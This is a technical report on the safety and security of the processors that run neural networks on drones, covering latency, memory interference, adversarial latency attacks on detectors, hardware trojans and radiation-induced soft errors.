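# Safety and security of the processors that run machine learning on drones

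## What computers run machine learning on a drone, and how can they fail?

Every multirotor drone carries a flight controller, a small computer that reads the motion sensors, keeps the aircraft stable and drives the motors. Many drones also carry a companion computer, which is more powerful and runs neural networks. A neural network turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as the distance to a tree. It does this through millions of multiplications and additions, using stored numbers called weights that are set during training. An accelerator is a processor, or part of one, built to do this arithmetic quickly.

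Drones carry the chip that runs the neural network because sending the work to a data centre by radio adds delay, and the link can drop out. *A Survey on the Convergence of Edge Computing and AI for UAVs* (McEnroe, Wang and Liyanage, 2022) puts the delay of reaching a cloud server at more than 80 milliseconds. Safety concerns accidental failures of the onboard chip, such as an answer that comes too late or a bit in memory changed by radiation, while security concerns deliberate attacks. The evidence on both is uneven. Results from a flying drone are the strongest evidence, followed by laboratory measurements on a drone-class chip, then simulations and tests on unrelated hardware.

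### From camera to motors

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes every step from image to propeller for a 966-gram racing drone that beat three human champion pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its companion computer is a Jetson Orin NX, an NVIDIA module about seven centimetres long. The camera sends it 90 images a second. Software reduces each image to a square of 384 by 384 pixels around the spot where the next gates of the course should appear. A GPU (graphics processing unit, an accelerator with many small arithmetic units working in parallel) then runs a network that marks the pixels belonging to a gate.

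A program then finds the corners of the gate, discards any that lie too far from their predicted positions, and uses ordinary geometry to calculate the drone's position from the rest. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merges this position with readings from the accelerometer and gyroscope. The companion computer sends the result to the flight controller, where a second, much smaller network with three layers of 64 neurons converts it into motor commands 500 times a second.

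In the fastest successful flight, 963 of 1,620 images yielded enough corners to calculate a position, and the filter relied on the motion sensors between those images. The system routinely loses single images, but not many in a row.

On most drones, neural networks do not control the motors directly. Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, flew one such drone, of similar weight and with the same companion computer. One network compresses each depth image (an image whose pixels hold distances) into 128 numbers. A second network estimates the risk of collision for 256 possible short movements. The companion computer then sends a velocity command to a flight controller running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, which uses conventional control code to drive the motors.

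This division only partly limits the harm a bad answer can do. An earlier version of the networks completed only 5 of 15 flights in a dense spruce forest, even though the flight controller reliably tracked its commanded speed. The controller will follow a command even if it leads into a tree. Del Col and colleagues therefore added a simple geometric supervisor, which blocks any direction in which the depth image shows an obstacle too close. They describe it as "a formal guarantee of safety", which is too strong. Three of 15 flights in the thickest undergrowth still failed, mainly because the camera missed thin branches. The supervisor also runs on the same Jetson module as the networks and reads the same depth image, so one hardware fault could make both fail.

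A plain serial cable often connects the two computers. The racing drone in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) uses one to send 200 commands a second from an Orin NX to its flight controller. Some products combine the two computers instead. The VOXL 2, which *From Photons to Physics* (2025) describes, has a CPU, a GPU, a neural accelerator and PX4 flight control in a 16-gram package. This saves weight but leaves less hardware separating the flight control code from faults in the vision software.

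### Five kinds of processor

A microcontroller puts a simple processor, a small memory and the connections to sensors and motors on one chip. The racing drone's flight controller is an STM32H743, which runs at 480 MHz. Its motor network needs roughly ten thousand multiplications per pass, or five million a second, so the chip has plenty of time to spare. On the smallest drones, a microcontroller-class chip also has to run the vision. One such chip is the GAP8, which flies on the Crazyflie, a drone weighing under 50 grams. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) puts the power budget of specialised navigation chips for such aircraft at a few hundred milliwatts.

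Microcontrollers have the most predictable timing of the five. A larger processor keeps recently used data in a cache, so the time to fetch a number depends on what ran before. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) explains that the GAP8 microcontroller has no hardware-managed data caches. The programmer decides what sits in its fast memory. A small memory also has fewer bits for radiation to strike. Few programs run on such a chip, so a remote attacker has little to exploit, but anyone with physical access to the board can reach its pins.

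The multicore CPU is the general-purpose part of a companion computer. NVIDIA's data sheet for the Orin NX (2026) lists eight Arm Cortex-A78AE cores at up to 2 GHz, with a score of 167 on a standard test of integer speed. The whole module is rated at 10 to 40 watts, depending on the mode. A CPU can run anything, including the operating system and the network software, so most of the openings for malicious software are here. Its cores share a cache and main memory, so one program can delay another, which engineers call interference. The CPU is also slow at running neural networks. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a test on a drone computing platform in which a common object detector took 2,783 milliseconds and 6.33 joules per image on a CPU, compared with 35.7 milliseconds and 1.04 joules on a neural processing unit.

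Embedded GPUs close much of that gap while remaining programmable. NVIDIA advertises the 16-gigabyte Orin NX at 157 trillion operations a second, but that figure applies only to 8-bit arithmetic in the 40-watt mode on "sparse" networks, in which a set share of the weights is zero and the hardware skips them. For ordinary dense networks the figure is 78 trillion. Two separate deep-learning accelerators on the same chip supply about half of the 157 trillion. In 32-bit arithmetic, the GPU's general-purpose cores reach 2.4 trillion. These are all NVIDIA's peak figures and were not measured in flight.

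Protection against memory errors is more limited. In its comparison of the Orin family, NVIDIA marks only the AGX Orin Industrial as having error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair flipped ones. That module draws up to 75 watts. The smaller Orin NX's listed security features include secure boot (a chain of signature checks on the software at start-up), memory encryption, and monitors for abnormal voltage, clock and temperature. NVIDIA warns that the supplied software may not support everything the hardware can do, so a given drone may not use every feature on the data sheet.

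Much of a neural processing unit (NPU) is a grid of multipliers. In a typical design, the weights stay in the grid while image data moves across it, and each multiplier adds its product to a running sum and passes the sum to the next multiplier. One fetch from memory can then serve many multiplications, which saves time and energy. The Israeli chip maker Hailo rates its Hailo-8 at 26 trillion operations a second, with a typical power draw of 2.5 watts. The company's own benchmarks suggest a slightly higher draw, with every network listed in *The World's Best Performing AI Processor for Edge Devices* using between 3.0 and 5.6 watts. The detector YOLOv8m runs at 140 images a second on 4.7 watts. The chip also needs a host computer, and these figures exclude the host's power.

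These chips gain this efficiency by giving up flexibility. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026) notes that the fixed design restricts which operations, number formats and network shapes a model may use. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks on neural accelerators in general, point out that these chips mostly follow a predetermined schedule without conditional branches. This makes delays easier to predict. It also weakens one side channel (a leak of information through timing, power use or electromagnetic emission), because an attacker who measures timing learns little more than how long each layer takes. However, the grid can reduce reliability, because a single corrupted weight enters every sum that uses it.

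An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose circuits the user can change by loading a configuration file. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators* describes a drone computer in which a Zynq-7020, combining an FPGA with Arm cores, handles the sensors and stabilises the aircraft while a GPU does the perception. The FPGA was more than twice as energy-efficient as the GPU at preparing the sensor data. Because each task can have its own circuit, the delay is short and nearly constant. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) lists this and low energy use as the main advantages of FPGAs, and the specialised design effort as a drawback. The common type of FPGA stores its configuration in ordinary memory cells, so a flipped bit can alter the circuit, and the error persists until someone reloads the file. An attacker can also change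 the circuit by replacing the file.

### What weight and power do to the design

The racing drone in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO* weighs about 960 grams and carries a battery of roughly 31 watt-hours. An NVIDIA Orin NX module drawing 40 watts would drain that battery in about 45 minutes, even with the motors off. The drone also has to shed all of that power as heat, and the module slows down when its chip reaches 99 °C. These limits leave designers less room for safety margins than they would have in a car or a data centre.

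Drones can save weight by having all processors share a single memory. On the Orin NX, the CPU, the GPU and the camera input share 16 gigabytes of memory, which delivers at most 102.4 gigabytes a second. Dividing the dense 8-bit throughput by that rate gives about 760 operations per byte. A network that performs fewer operations on each byte it fetches leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time, and any other program that uses the memory increases that idle time. Sharing also concentrates the risk, because the camera images, the weights and the navigation software are all stored in the same memory chips.

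Storing a network's numbers in fewer bits reduces the memory it needs. Training normally uses 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, which store a value and an exponent, like scientific notation. Quantization replaces them with small integers. In the simplest scheme, each weight *w* becomes an integer *q* between −128 and 127, with *w* ≈ *s* × *q*, where *s* is a scale shared by a group of weights. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, *s* is about 0.008, and rounding changes each weight by at most half of *s*. The network takes a quarter of the memory it needs at 32 bits, usually with a small loss of accuracy. McEnroe and colleagues write that 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic can sometimes cut energy use by orders of magnitude.

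Quantization, which engineers use to save energy, can also limit the damage from a flipped bit. Flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit integer changes the weight in this example by about 1, whereas flipping the highest exponent bit of the 32-bit floating-point number 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate everything the network computes afterwards.

Drones rely on commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) chips, which their makers did not design for aircraft or document to aviation standards. Designing a chip costs far more than most drone makers could recover, so they buy chips developed for phones, cars and robots. These chips offer excellent performance for their weight, but drone makers don't get the internal design, and without it they cannot easily show how a chip behaves when something inside it goes wrong.

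### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the original cause of a problem, such as a broken wire or a particle striking a memory cell. An error is the wrong value or state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the system stops doing its job. Many faults never produce an error, and many errors never lead to a failure, because later steps discard the wrong value or correct it.

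The racing drone had a fault, errors and failures in real flights. The fault was that its long camera cables bent under acceleration and touched other parts, including a storage drive that gave off electrical noise. The resulting errors were corrupted images, which made up between 8% and 75% of all images across ten recorded flights. Most did no harm because the network found no gates in the damaged areas and two later checks rejected implausible positions. The drone completed the full course with half its images corrupted. Two of the ten flights ended in crashes, one after the camera failed completely and one after the drone had flown more than 25 metres without a valid image. Although this fault was in a cable rather than a processor, an error that starts inside a chip spreads through the system in the same way.

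The most common concern inside the chip is the soft error, a temporary change to a stored or computed bit that does not damage the hardware. A soft error that affects the computation can cause a detected unrecoverable error, which is a crash, hang or flagged fault that stops the computation until a restart. It can also cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong result with no sign of failure. If the companion computer stops sending data during flight, the flight controller can detect this and switch to hovering or landing, provided it has been programmed to do so. It has no simple way to detect a wrong position that arrives on time and in the right format.

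*A Survey on UAV Computing Platforms* (Ahmed and Jenihhin, 2022) was the first broad review of drone processors and how they fail. It catalogues the processors used for flight control, vision and communication, then traces faults from the chip through the software to the aircraft and, where there is one, the swarm. At each layer, an error is either masked or passes to the next. Ahmed and Jenihhin therefore argue that each layer should monitor its own health and report to the one above. The idea is sensible, but they did not build or test it.

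Ahmed and Jenihhin found only 29 papers on reliability, 12 of which examined particular faults. According to their table, eight of those 12 dealt mainly with sensors, actuators and navigation. The other four dealt with errors in the computing chip, and only two of these with a neural-network accelerator, in both cases an FPGA. One experiment in their survey found that a quantized network layer on an FPGA was 39% less sensitive to radiation. Their table of neural accelerators for drones also consists of FPGA designs, whereas the racing drone and the forest drone both run their vision on a GPU. They say little about missed deadlines and place security outside their explicit focus, though they acknowledge that security and reliability may depend on each other.

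### Who might attack, and what they can reach

Securing a drone against attack can also make it less safe. In *Critical Sensor Failure Analysis for Proactive Mitigation in Secure System-on-Chip for UAVs*, Parmar, Sundar and colleagues connected a real flight controller to a simulated aircraft and fed it false sensor readings. With the worst gyroscope fault, the drone was lost after 0.91 seconds. Starting an emergency landing took 0.35 seconds, leaving 0.56 seconds to detect the fault. The most accurate detection network took 0.74 seconds on a small accelerator beside the flight controller and less than a tenth of a millisecond on a large Jetson module. But to reach the Jetson, the data had to cross a cable that an attacker might tamper with, and they estimated that encrypting and authenticating it would bring the total to almost two seconds, far more than the 0.56 available. They trace most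 of this delay to one slow security block and expect better hardware to remove it.

How much protection a drone needs depends on what access the attacker has. A remote attacker can only send radio messages, connect to network services, or change the scene in front of the camera. It cannot directly read the chip's memory or disturb its voltage. It must first exploit a flaw in a program that listens to the network, which makes it an attacker who can run code on the drone.

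An attacker whose software is already on the companion computer is in a much stronger position. That software may have come in through a break-in or as part of a third-party application that the operator installed. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker with full control of the host processor can read the data bound for the accelerator without a hardware attack. Even a program with fewer rights shares the memory, caches and power supply with its target. It may be able to flip bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows (Rowhammer), or to infer what the accelerator is doing from the chip's own power readings. The security literature often calls such attacks "remote" because nobody touches the device, but the term is misleading for drones because many of these attacks need code running on board.

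An attacker with physical access to the drone can do the most, and such access is realistic because drones crash, get lost and are sold in shops. The attacker can tap the lines between processor and memory, read memory chips shortly after power-off, measure power use and emissions, or disturb the voltage and clock to force errors. How much of this is possible depends on the chip's design. According to the distributor Mouser's *Hailo Hailo-8 AI Processor*, the Hailo-8 keeps all the memory it needs on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so there are no external memory lines to tap, although the weights still have to arrive from a host computer. The Orin NX has separate memory chips and relies on encryption instead.

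A supplier can tamper with a processor before it is installed in a drone. Lee and colleagues describe hardware trojans, which are hidden circuits added during design or manufacture to leak data, corrupt results or drain the battery. A trojan that responds only to a rare trigger can pass every normal factory test. Their review covers neural accelerators in general and contains no case from a drone. Still, the buyer of a COTS device would have difficulty ruling out a trojan, because finding an extra circuit generally requires comparing the chip with its original design, which the maker does not publish.

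## Can the onboard computer answer in time?

A drone keeps moving while its companion computer interprets the camera's images. How long the computer can take depends on the drone's speed, how hard it can brake and how far ahead it can see. A short calculation with these quantities shows why delay matters and why a faster chip eventually stops helping.

### The highest safe speed

Suppose a drone flies at speed *v* towards a wall, and its camera can detect the wall from a distance *d*. For a reaction time *T*, the drone carries on at full speed while the computer receives the image, processes it and sends a command. In that time it covers a distance *vT*. It then brakes with a constant deceleration *a* and covers another *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. At the highest safe speed, these distances add up to exactly the sensing range:

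*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *d*

This is a quadratic equation in *v*, and its positive solution is

*v* = *a*(√(*T*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *T*)

For a deceleration of 5 m/s², about half the strength of gravity, the highest safe speeds in metres per second are:

| Reaction time | 5 m range | 10 m range | 20 m range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 6.6 | 9.5 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 s | 5.0 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| 1 s | 3.7 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

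With a camera range of 10 metres, cutting the reaction time from 1 second to 0.1 raises the drone's maximum safe speed by 3.3 m/s. Cutting it from 0.1 seconds to zero would add only another 0.5 m/s, because braking already takes up nearly all of the distance. Doubling the camera's range to 20 metres instead would add 4.1 m/s.

The equation assumes that the obstacle stands still, that the camera detects it as soon as it comes into range, and that the drone stops instead of swerving. It also requires the full delay between the obstacle coming into range and the motors responding, which is usually not clear from the frame rate. If several stages of processing overlap, a computer can deliver 30 answers a second and still take 100 milliseconds to produce each one. An obstacle that comes into range just after one image is also missed until the next, which adds as much as 33 milliseconds at 30 images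 a second.

The forest drone that Del Col and colleagues flew with a Jetson Orin NX goes from image to command more than ten times a second, which roughly matches the top row of the table. Newer planners are much faster. The one in *FlowPilot* (2026) takes 10.2 milliseconds on an Orin NX, and the drone carrying it reached 10 m/s outdoors. *RiskFly* (2026) reports 9.3 milliseconds for its planner on an Orin NX and 14.0 on the Rockchip RK3588, a cheaper class of chip with its own neural processing unit. In the 10-metre example, this 4.7-millisecond difference changes the safe speed by about 0.02 m/s.

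The drone in *APG-Planner* (2026) reached about 11 m/s in a forest using a camera with a range of 15 metres. For that range, a delay of 0.1 seconds and the same gentle braking, the equation gives 11.8 m/s. This drone can brake harder because its motors produce three times the thrust needed to hover. When nothing else competes for the chip, the average processing speed of a current companion computer rarely limits the drone's flight speed.

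### Why a faster chip can make a drone slower

Computing time was a tighter limit on older hardware. *MAVBench* (Boroujerdian, Genc and colleagues, 2019) connected a real Jetson TX2, an earlier NVIDIA module, to a simulated drone. In its package-delivery task, mapping the surroundings took 630 milliseconds, planning a path took 182, and finding the drone's position took 55. A few small steps bring the total to 871 milliseconds, the same figure *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) gives for a typical drone pipeline. With that delay, the example drone could fly at 6.6 m/s.

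Boroujerdian and colleagues then varied the number of active processor cores and their clock speed. Faster settings cut the delivery mission's time by up to 84% and its energy use by up to 82%. A faster chip draws more power, but it also shortens the flight, which saves more energy than the chip uses because the rotors draw most of the power. On a real 3DR Solo drone fitted with a power meter, the rotors drew about 20 times as much as everything else. The benefit depends on the task. In a crop-scanning mission, where the drone plans its path only once, faster computing made almost no difference.

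The extra weight of a faster computer can offset the benefit of its speed. *Roofline Model for UAVs* (Krishnan, Wan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equation to plot a drone's safe speed against the number of decisions its computer makes per second. The curve rises steeply and then flattens into a "roof", whose height depends on the sensing range and the drone's acceleration. A heavier computer lowers the roof because it reduces the drone's acceleration.

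One comparison tested two computers for a DJI Spark, a small consumer drone. The Nvidia AGX module processed 230 images a second, compared with 150 for a 47-gram Intel stick. But the AGX weighs 280 grams and needs a 162-gram heatsink to get rid of 30 watts, so the model predicted a lower safe speed with it. Halving the AGX's power would halve the heatsink's weight and raise the predicted speed by 75%. A backup computer also adds weight, and adding a second TX2 to a larger drone lowered its predicted speed by a third.

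Those comparisons are calculations, but Krishnan and colleagues also tested the model in flight. They built four drones on the same frame and flew each one towards a stopping line three metres away, recording the flights with motion-capture cameras. For the lightest drone, the model predicted a safe speed of 2.13 m/s. The drone stopped reliably at 1.9 m/s, but at 2.0 m/s it overran the line in two of five trials. They put the model's error at 5.1% to 9.5% across the four drones, with the predictions too high. They see this as useful because a chip chosen for the higher speed will always be fast enough, but a speed limit set using the model could let a drone fly too fast to stop safely.

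The predicted effect of weight is less certain. A computer and battery 210 grams heavier lowered the predicted speed from 2.13 to 1.51 m/s, a drop of 29% (Krishnan and colleagues write 41%, which is how much faster the lighter drone is). But in their table, the heavier drone weighs 1,830 grams and its four motors can lift about 1,740 grams in total, so it could not take off. Either one of the weights is wrong or the motors can lift more than the table lists.

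Computing time still severely limits the smallest drones. Krishnan and colleagues considered Navion, a chip that tracks a drone's position at 172 images a second on 2 milliwatts. Navion does no mapping or path planning. With those included, the whole cycle took 810 milliseconds, and it would have to run 21 times faster for the nano-drone they studied to reach its top speed. Another chip, PULP, handled the entire task with one neural network at six images a second and needed to be 4.3 times faster.

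*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* warns that interrupting perception for just 20 to 40 milliseconds can destabilise such an aircraft. That is hard to reconcile with PULP, which produces an answer only every 167 milliseconds. The limit more plausibly applies to the motion-sensor loop in the flight controller, which keeps the drone level without the camera.

### Why the average misleads

The equation has to hold for the slowest answer that the drone acts on. Engineers therefore look for the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can take on a given processor. On a simple microcontroller, they can often calculate it from the program and the chip's documentation. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) explains that this is much harder on a chip with several cores, because the cores share so much hardware. Many developers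 measure execution time instead, but a later run could take longer than any run in the test.

*Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (Swami and Chougule, 2026) shows that some runs can take much longer than the average. Swami and Chougule ran a small image-recognition network on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano, a smaller relative of the Orin NX, while another program put light pressure on the memory. The average time rose by 20%, from 1.23 to 1.47 milliseconds. The 99th percentile (the time that only one run in a hundred exceeds) rose by 26%. The slowest of 2,000 runs took 6.8 milliseconds, more than five times the undisturbed average.

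A delay of five milliseconds hardly affects braking. It is unclear whether a larger network would slow down by the same factor or by the same few milliseconds. The sample is also small. A drone that processes 30 images a second for 20 minutes runs its network 36,000 times, so it will probably have delays that did not appear in this test.

On the CPU of the same board, the network took an average of 171 milliseconds per run, and the runs clustered near 80, between 120 and 160, and around 200 milliseconds. Memory pressure raised this average by only 4%, but one of the five test sessions settled at 198 milliseconds. A drone in that state would be slow for the whole session, and the overall average would barely show it.

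Swami and Chougule also timed the runs externally with a logic analyser wired to a pin that the Jetson switched at the start and end of each run. When another program wrote heavily to storage, the Jetson's own log recorded every run as normal, but the analyser missed some or all of the pulses in all three sessions. They could not always tell whether the Jetson or the recording computer was at fault. Even so, a drone's own timing log is weak evidence that it met its deadlines.

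Measurements of drone software also show that some runs take much longer than usual. In real flights reported in *LNN-Fly* (2026), the navigation network took about 2.5 milliseconds, apparently on average, and about 28 at the slow end. *OmniRisk* (2026) tested its planner on an Orin NX with other processes running. The planner finished within 46 milliseconds in 95% of cases, but with six moving obstacles it missed 3% of its deadlines. The drone can briefly follow its previous plan after an isolated miss, but several misses in a row would add directly to its reaction time.

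### Heat

A chip that gets too hot lowers its own clock speed, which is called throttling. The delay then grows partway through a flight, too late for a short ground test to detect. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ThermE*, ran a language model continuously on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. The first lasting clock reduction came after 22 minutes, at almost 99 °C. Between 45 and 150 minutes, the wait for the first word of each answer was 2.43 times as long as before throttling, but each later word took only 11% longer. The clock recovered only after a restart.

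The CPU and GPU also heat each other because they share a heatsink. In the same laboratory, each degree of GPU warming raised the CPU's temperature by 0.86 degrees. A mapping program on the CPU can therefore use up the thermal margin available to a vision network on the GPU.

Whether a drone's computer gets hot enough to slow down depends on its cooling. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Jetson under sustained load stayed at or below 65 °C, while a Raspberry Pi began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes and lost about 24% of its speed. Moving the work from the Pi's CPU to an attached neural processing unit kept the board near 55 °C, and it did not slow down. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), an older Raspberry Pi 4 without a fan stayed at or below 53 °C in a half-hour test. These were all bench tests. Air from the propellers should help cool the computer in flight, but not while the drone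 is waiting on a hot roof to take off.

Designers can avoid unexpected slowdowns by lowering the clock in advance. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) recorded 1,823 throttling events in 30 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan. Capping its clock at three quarters of the maximum reduced the frame rate by only about 15% and the board's power use by about 26%. The drone's speed limit then has to be based on the slower setting. The same applies to a drone that changes power mode to save its battery. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, a Jetson Orin Nano took 183 seconds to finish a job in its 15-watt mode and 446 seconds in its 7-watt mode.

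### Waiting for the GPU and the memory

A chip that stays cool can still answer late if several programs need the same part of it. The CPU starts each piece of GPU work, and networks that share a GPU often have to take turns. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) divides each network's time into computing, launching work on the GPU, restarting an interrupted CPU thread, and waiting while blocked. On an Orin Nano, blocking was negligible with one or two processes. The time lost to launches and restarts grew with the number of processes.

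Giving each network its own share of the GPU's cores removes only part of the problem. *PairSight* (2026), a study of GPU sharing in general, models the time a piece of work takes as

*T* ≈ *T*compute + *N* × (*L* + *Q*)

where *N* is the number of requests to the shared cache and memory, *L* is the normal delay for each, and *Q* is the extra time spent queueing behind other programs. A network that does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches can hide most of this delay, while one that constantly fetches new data cannot. *Q* also depends on the neighbouring program, so testing a network alone says little about its speed in company.

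On Jetson modules the CPU and GPU share one memory, so the queue affects both. *Ripple* (2026) measured the effect on the GB10, an NVIDIA chip that isn't made for drones but shares memory in the same way. A CPU program normally waited 126 nanoseconds for a number from memory, but 284 when GPU traffic was heavy. The CPU ran at the same speed and found its data in the cache as often as before, so the delay came from the memory itself responding more slowly. A CPU program could read 150 gigabytes a second when the GPU's data fitted into the GPU's own cache, but only about 85 when that data spilled into main memory.

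CPU cores that share a cache also delay each other. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) tested three chips, including NVIDIA's Orin and the RK3588. Reserving part of the cache for a critical program worked less well on the Orin than on the RK3568, and some ways of dividing the cache caused a worse slowdown than leaving it undivided. But the Orin's cores are grouped into clusters with separate caches, and moving the disruptive program to another cluster removed nearly all of the delay in that test. This is a simple precaution for a drone, but GPU traffic still reaches the same memory chips. Aircraft certification sets objectives for bounding such interference, and an average slowdown does not establish the maximum delay.

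### Software that floods the memory

An attacker who can run a program on the drone can cause this interference on purpose. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, using a real quadcopter whose only computer, a Raspberry Pi 3, ran both the flight control and the untrusted software. They confined the untrusted software to one of the four processor cores and to a container, a Linux feature that gives a program its own restricted view of the system. In mid-flight, they started a program inside the container that read or wrote large amounts of memory without pause. The drone began to drift almost at once and crashed shortly afterwards. Confining the program to one core did not prevent this because all four cores share the memory.

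One of the measures in the ContainerDrone defence is a tool called MemGuard, which limits how many times each core can access memory in each short period and blocks requests beyond that limit. With MemGuard on, the drone wobbled under the same attack and then steadied.

ContainerDrone also keeps a simple flight program outside the container, ready to take over from the advanced one inside. A monitor switches to the simple program when too long passes without a command or when the drone's tilt strays too far from its target. This worked when the attacker shut down the advanced program. It also worked when the attacker flooded the connection between the two programs with messages, although the drone flew in widening circles until the monitor switched programs.

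This evidence comes from a flying drone, but one with an unusual design. On most drones with a companion computer, a separate flight controller with its own memory would keep the aircraft level during such an attack, though the drone would lose its vision or receive commands late. Single-package products such as the VOXL 2 are closer to the drone that crashed. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot break out of the container, and they ran ordinary Linux where their design calls for a formally verified operating system.

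MemGuard also fails to limit GPU traffic on newer hardware, because it counts only memory requests from CPU cores. *Ripple* reports a similar limit on the GB10, where controls on the CPU side cannot change the GPU's share of the memory. *Protecting real-time GPU kernels on integrated CPU-GPU SoC platforms* (2017) describes an earlier system, BWLOCK++, that protects GPU tasks from CPU memory traffic. On a Jetson TX2, it restricts the less important CPU cores whenever a critical GPU task is running. That suits a drone whose obstacle detection runs on the GPU, as long as the GPU runs only trusted software.

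Limits on total traffic are also wasteful. Memory chips consist of banks that work in parallel, and requests that all land in one bank queue there even when the others are idle. A limit on total traffic has to be very strict to guard against that case. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time System* (2026) sets a separate limit for each bank. This neutralised attacks on a single bank and let unprotected programs do 5.74 times as much work on average as they did under a regulator that treats all banks together. The work is about real-time computers in general, not drones specifically.

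### Images that slow the detector

An attacker may also be able to slow the computer through the camera images. Many object detectors propose far more boxes than there are objects and then remove the duplicates. This removal step, called non-maximum suppression, compares overlapping boxes and keeps the most confident one. *Overload* (2023) explains that designers long ignored the step's running time because it is negligible on clean test images and powerful GPUs. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models the running time as constant up to a certain number of boxes and proportional to the square of the number beyond that, where ten times as many boxes take about a hundred times as long.

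A latency attack makes small changes to an image so that the detector reports hundreds or thousands of objects that are not there. Wang and colleagues found that such attacks could slow a detector on a Jetson Orin NX to 13 images a second. They retrained the detector on attacked images, concentrating on the background, where false objects appear most easily. This brought the speed back to 43 images a second.

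The retraining lowered accuracy on normal images. One detector's score fell from 73.3 to 68.9 out of 100 on a standard set of everyday photographs, and from 50.7 to 34.6 on street scenes, which contain many small objects. A drone looking for distant obstacles may well face the larger loss.

The attacks may do less harm through delay than through lost accuracy. At thirteen images a second, the detector takes about 77 milliseconds per image, compared with 23 after the defence. For the example drone with a 10-metre range, the extra delay lowers the safe speed by only about 0.3 m/s. But under one of the attacks, the unprotected detector's accuracy on the everyday photographs fell from 73.3 to 4.5, so it would have failed to guide the drone even if it had been fast.

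Newer detectors avoid the vulnerable step. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested three on a Jetson AGX Orin and found that their running time stayed within 1% whatever the image contained. False detections instead delayed the tracker, which links objects from one image to the next. The tracker compares every new detection with every object it already follows, so false detections add work for as long as it keeps them in memory.

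When each pixel changed by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with a common tracker. No image missed the 33-millisecond deadline. With a limit of 32 levels, one combination took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

Gu and colleagues used recorded street scenes, not drone footage, and assumed an attacker who knows the detector and can alter images between the camera and the network. Someone with that much access could do more direct damage, for example by hiding a real obstacle. Gu and colleagues also note that several earlier latency attacks lost most of their effect when other researchers repeated them on different hardware. A planner that turns a depth image directly into a path may have no list of objects for an attacker to flood. Planners that treat each obstacle separately can slow down even without an attacker.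 In the *OmniRisk* tests, one planner used for comparison took more than 1,400 milliseconds and missed 96% of its deadlines.

The simplest defence is to cap how many detections reach the tracker. For the detector that reports the most objects, Gu and colleagues found that a cap of ten reduced the slowdown from 8% to 1% but discarded 58% of the detections in normal images. A cap of 40 kept 97% of them but barely reduced the slowdown. Even a strict cap protects only the timing, because an attacker who makes false objects look more convincing than real ones could keep all the real ones from reaching the tracker.

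## How often does radiation corrupt the computation?

A companion computer can deliver a wrong answer on time, and natural radiation is one cause of such errors. Researchers measure its effect by running a chip in a particle beam. All the measurements below come from such laboratory tests, not from drones in flight, and some were made on drone-class chips and others on larger hardware. They imply that radiation errors are very rare on small drones near the ground and several hundred times more frequent on drones that cruise as high as airliners.

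### From a cosmic ray to a flipped bit

Cosmic rays are fast atomic nuclei from space, mostly single protons. When one strikes the upper atmosphere, it sets off a cascade of particles, including neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they pass easily through air, plastic and metal. Blocking most of them takes a metre or more of concrete, so a drone can't carry enough shielding.

Nearly all neutrons pass through a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus and knocks out charged fragments, which free electrons along a short track. A memory cell holds its bit as a small electric charge, and the bit flips if the cell collects enough of the freed electrons. In the circuits that do arithmetic, the freed electrons cause a brief pulse of current, which causes an error only if a storage element captures it before it fades. Either way, the result is a soft error, which lasts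 until a new value is written to the same place.

### From one chip to a fleet

A chip's cross-section is the number of errors divided by the number of particles that struck each square centimetre. Its unit is an area, so it can be pictured as a target on the chip: a particle that hits the target causes an error. Multiplying it by the flux, the number of particles arriving per square centimetre per hour, gives the expected number of errors per hour:

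error rate = cross-section × flux

If a chip of one square centimetre had a cross-section of, for example, 10⁻⁹ cm², one in a billion of the neutrons that hit it would cause an error. The standard flux, for New York City at sea level, is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. At that rate, the chip would have 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ errors an hour, or one in about 8,800 years of continuous use.

Aircraft engineers conventionally use a flux of about 6,000 at 12 kilometres, the nominal value for middle latitudes in the avionics standard IEC 62396. At that flux, the same chip would suffer an error every 167,000 hours, or about 19 years.

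A fleet of 50,000 drones that each fly 200 hours a year flies 10 million hours a year. If this chip ran throughout every flight, the fleet would have 0.13 errors a year at sea level, or one every seven or eight years, and 60 a year at 12 kilometres.

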